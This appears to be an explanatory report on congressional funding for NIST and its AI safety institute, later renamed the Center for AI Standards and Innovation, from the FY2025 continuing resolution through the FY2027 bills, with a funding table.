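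House Republicans released a continuing resolution for the rest of the year on March 8. The House passed it on March 11 by 217 votes to 213, the Senate passed it on March 14 by 54 to 46, and Trump signed it the next day. The Computing Research Association's *Congress Races to Pass Year-Long CR Ahead of Friday Deadline* (2025) blamed the impasse partly on a split between Republicans who wanted deep cuts and those who did not. Democrats wanted a binding promise that Trump would respect the budgets Congress passed. The association had long feared a full-year continuing resolution, but it preferred level funding to the cuts of 20 to 30 percent that some members sought.

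### What the full-year law gave NIST

By default, the law gave agencies their FY2024 amounts under FY2024 conditions. Section 1301 made exceptions for six CJS accounts, two of them at NIST. It set the research account at $857,159,000 and the construction account at $87,758,000, according to the text in the Congressional Record, *Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025* (2025). Manufacturing programs stayed at $212 million under the default rule.

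NIST's total fell 21 percent, from $1,460.0 million to $1,157.0 million. The entire $303 million drop came from earmarks, which Congress did not renew for any agency. The amounts for NIST's own research, buildings and manufacturing programs were the same as in FY2024, to the dollar. The end of the earmarks offset the whole $223 million cut to the research account, though the Computing Research Association wrote only that it "may soften" the cut.

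This result put funding for research at NIST's own laboratories almost halfway between the two bills of summer 2024, $99.9 million above the House bill and $108 million below the Senate bill.

With level funding, NIST could still buy less than the year before. It had requested $56.2 million to reverse the FY2024 cut and cover rising costs. Of that, $22.9 million was for rising costs, which NIST said included pay, benefits and rent. Without the $22.9 million, NIST had to absorb the equivalent of a 2.7 percent cut before it could put any new money into AI.

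The law did not stop NIST from expanding the institute. Section 1104 barred agencies from starting or resuming an activity only if Congress had "specifically prohibited" it in FY2024, and Congress had not prohibited the institute. The Defense Department faced a much stricter rule, under which it could start only those new projects that appeared in one of two specified defense bills.

### The fate of the $10 million ceiling

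The full-year law came with no explanatory statement or committee report, so the reports on the 2024 House and Senate bills did not apply to it, according to the Congressional Research Service. That removed the Senate committee's permission to spend up to $47.7 million more on AI and the House committee's encouragement of red teaming.

The status of the earlier $10 million ceiling is less clear. Section 1105 continued the conditions of the FY2024 appropriations acts, but the ceiling was in an accompanying explanatory statement. The new law mentioned such statements in two provisions, neither of which renewed the ceiling. One canceled the earmarks listed in the statements, and the other required agencies to prepare their FY2025 spending plans with at least the level of detail set in the statements.

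In May 2025, a coalition letter published by Public Knowledge said the law had extended "this funding structure" through September. That reasonably describes what the appropriators expected, but the ceiling had never legally bound NIST and did not become binding in March 2025. The notice rule in section 505 of the FY2024 act did carry over.

The Commerce Department had 45 days, until April 29, to send the committees its spending plan. The law did not require the department to publish the plan. Later budget documents partly show what NIST did with the money.

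### Outside money and unspent money

The institute's one other source of funds was the Technology Modernization Fund, which the General Services Administration (GSA) manages to pay for technology projects across the government. In July 2024 the fund awarded the institute $10 million to test AI models and build evaluation tools that other federal agencies could use, according to GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024). The award was as large as the institute's ceiling for a full year and took no money from NIST's other laboratories.

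NIST probably received the $10 million in two parts. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) lists a $5.7 million transfer from GSA for "IT modernization" in FY2024, and the following year's submission lists $4.3 million more in FY2025. The two add up to $10 million, although neither entry names the institute.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* shows $51.0 million for AI in FY2025, of which NIST committed only $38.2 million during the year. These figures cover all of NIST's AI work, including the institute's. Much of the apparent growth from the $35.0 million that NIST had reported a year earlier was probably relabeling. NIST had reorganized its budget categories in the meantime, and the number of AI positions went from 28 to 81 while the research account as a whole was losing staff.

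The unspent money helps separate the effects of the budget from those of the 2025 staff cuts. Axios' *Trump budget proposes big cuts to tech and science agencies* (2025) reports that the Trump administration's Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) cut jobs and canceled grants at science agencies that spring. NIST's research account paid for the equivalent of 2,218 full-time staff in FY2025, 16 percent below the 2,650 NIST had given for FY2024. The true fall may have been smaller, because the FY2024 figure is the enacted level and the FY2025 figure is an actual count.

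The unspent balance in NIST's research account grew from $51.2 million to $81.0 million that year, which suggests that a shortage of money was not the main limit on the agency's research. The level budget does not explain the increase. The loss of staff probably explains a good part of it, since NIST had fewer salaries to pay and managed fewer contracts. The late budget is another likely cause, because NIST had only five months left to use the money once its spending plan was due. The balance covers the whole account, so it does not show whether the institute itself had money to spare.

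The institute was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. The change did not affect FY2025 funding, because the amounts had become law almost three months earlier.

### FY2026: a minimum for AI and a ceiling for the center

The Trump administration published an outline of its FY2026 budget on May 2, 2025. Axios reported that the outline kept funding for AI and quantum initiatives level. The coalition letter of May 15 pointed out that the outline had only one line for NIST and did not mention the agency's AI work.

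The letter's 24 signatories asked House appropriators for the same $47.7 million increase as the year before. They relied on the previous administration's request because NIST had not yet submitted its new budget. Nearly 90 groups had signed the 2024 letter. Anthropic signed the new one, but OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon did not.

NIST's full request, which followed in June, would have cut the agency's own research by $150 million, to $707.2 million, and eliminated 579 positions in the research account, some of them already vacant. NIST wrote that the cuts would let it invest in priorities such as AI, but it requested no increases for any program.

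Appropriators in both chambers rejected cuts on that scale. The Senate committee approved $1.6 billion for NIST on July 17, an increase of $447 million (Friedman, *Senate appropriators advance fiscal 2026 spending bill*, 2025). The House bill provided $1.28 billion, $122.8 million more than in FY2025 (House Appropriations Committee, *Fiscal Year 2026 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act*, 2025). Such totals can include earmarks.

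Trump signed the final law on January 23, 2026, nearly four months into the fiscal year. NIST's total rose to $1,847.1 million, including $663.2 million for earmarks. The law rejected the $150 million cut to research, as the Senate Appropriations Committee said, but NIST's own research still lost $13.3 million, according to March budget slides by Szakal and a colleague.

The explanatory statement, quoted by the budget news service Federal Budget IQ, called for NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement science and "up to" $10 million on expanding that work through the center. Congress had set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole, but the center still had only a maximum of $10 million, as in 2024. An April 2026 letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) describes the $10 million as "allocated" to the center, which overstates how secure the money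 was.

NIST planned slightly more than the statement's figures, with $56.0 million for AI, including about $11 million for the center. It also expected to commit $70.0 million to AI during the year by using money left over from FY2025.

Total research funding was shrinking, so the money for this growth came from cuts to other laboratories. Funding for AI, quantum technology and biotechnology together rose by $49.3 million between FY2025 and FY2026, while funding for basic measurement science and calibration services fell by $56.8 million, or 15 percent. This shift fits Frank Lucas's 2024 concern about NIST's core programs, although quantum technology and biotechnology gained far more than AI.

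### FY2027: a request for the center alone

For FY2027, the Trump administration requested a large increase for the center and proposed cuts to most of NIST's other research. AI was the only program in the research account for which it requested an increase, asking for $16.1 million and 34 positions more. The request would cut quantum technology by $29.5 million and basic measurement science by $52.9 million.

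NIST said the increase would take the center's funding from $11 million to $27 million. In June 2026, Szakal and NIST's budget director put the new total at $28.0 million, apparently because they counted about $1 million for inflation. Both totals are close to the $30 million that Gina Raimondo had said the Biden administration wanted for the institute in FY2025.

This request was much clearer than the one in 2024, which had combined the institute with NIST's wider AI work. About $11 million would pay to rapidly test American and foreign models for capabilities, vulnerabilities and national security threats. Another $5 million would go to research and published evaluations, including work to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values." NIST planned to hire evaluation scientists and specialists in offensive cybersecurity, but none of the social scientists it had wanted in 2024.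 Testing for cyber, chemical and biological threats remained central, with a new emphasis on analyzing Chinese models.

NIST also chose a more useful performance measure, the number of reports it would publish on tests of advanced models. With the increase, it projected eight reports in 2027, rising to twelve by 2031. Without the increase, it projected four, rising to five. The count doesn't measure the quality of the tests, but it does concern the center's main job, and the lower projection gives Congress an idea of what the existing budget buys.

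The House bill followed the pattern of 2024. It would provide exactly $1 billion for the research account, but $274.6 million of that would go to earmarks. Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee put the resulting cut to NIST's own research at $119 million, or 14 percent. The laboratories would receive slightly less than the president requested.

The table shows the amounts in millions of dollars.

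| | FY2024 law | FY2025 law | FY2026 request | FY2026 law | FY2027 request | FY2027 House bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's own research | 857.2 | 857.2 | 707.2 | 843.9 | 729.2 | 725.4 |
| Earmarks in the research account | 222.8 | 0 | 0 | 405.3 | 0 | 274.6 |
| NIST's own buildings | 87.8 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 128.0 | 87.8 | 87.8 |
| Earmarks in the construction account | 80.2 | 0 | 0 | 257.9 | 0 | 0 |
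| Manufacturing programs | 212.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 | 37.0 | 212.0 |
| NIST total, with earmarks | 1,460.0 | 1,157.0 | 831.9 | 1,847.1 | 853.9 | 1,299.8 |
| NIST total, without earmarks | 1,157.0 | 1,157.0 | 831.9 | 1,183.9 | 853.9 | 1,025.2 |

In June 2026 the House science committee voted to put the center into law, nearly two years after it took up H.R. 9497. Appropriators would still decide the center's funding.

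The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its FY2027 CJS bill on November 12, six weeks into the fiscal year, as a draft for the committee to consider. The accompanying *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* lists AI among the fields in which the committee supports research at NIST and two other science agencies.

By then NIST was operating under another continuing resolution, which the House had cleared on September 1, a month before the fiscal year began, and which runs until December 11 (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). At the end of November, Congress had not finished the regular bills, and the White House had reportedly suggested extending the stopgap through March 31 (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Mike Rounds, one of the four senators who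 had asked for the institute's first $10 million, told reporters that he expected "a continuing resolution until sometime in February or March." While the stopgap lasts, NIST would have to fund any increase for the center from its existing research budget unless Congress makes an exception for the agency.
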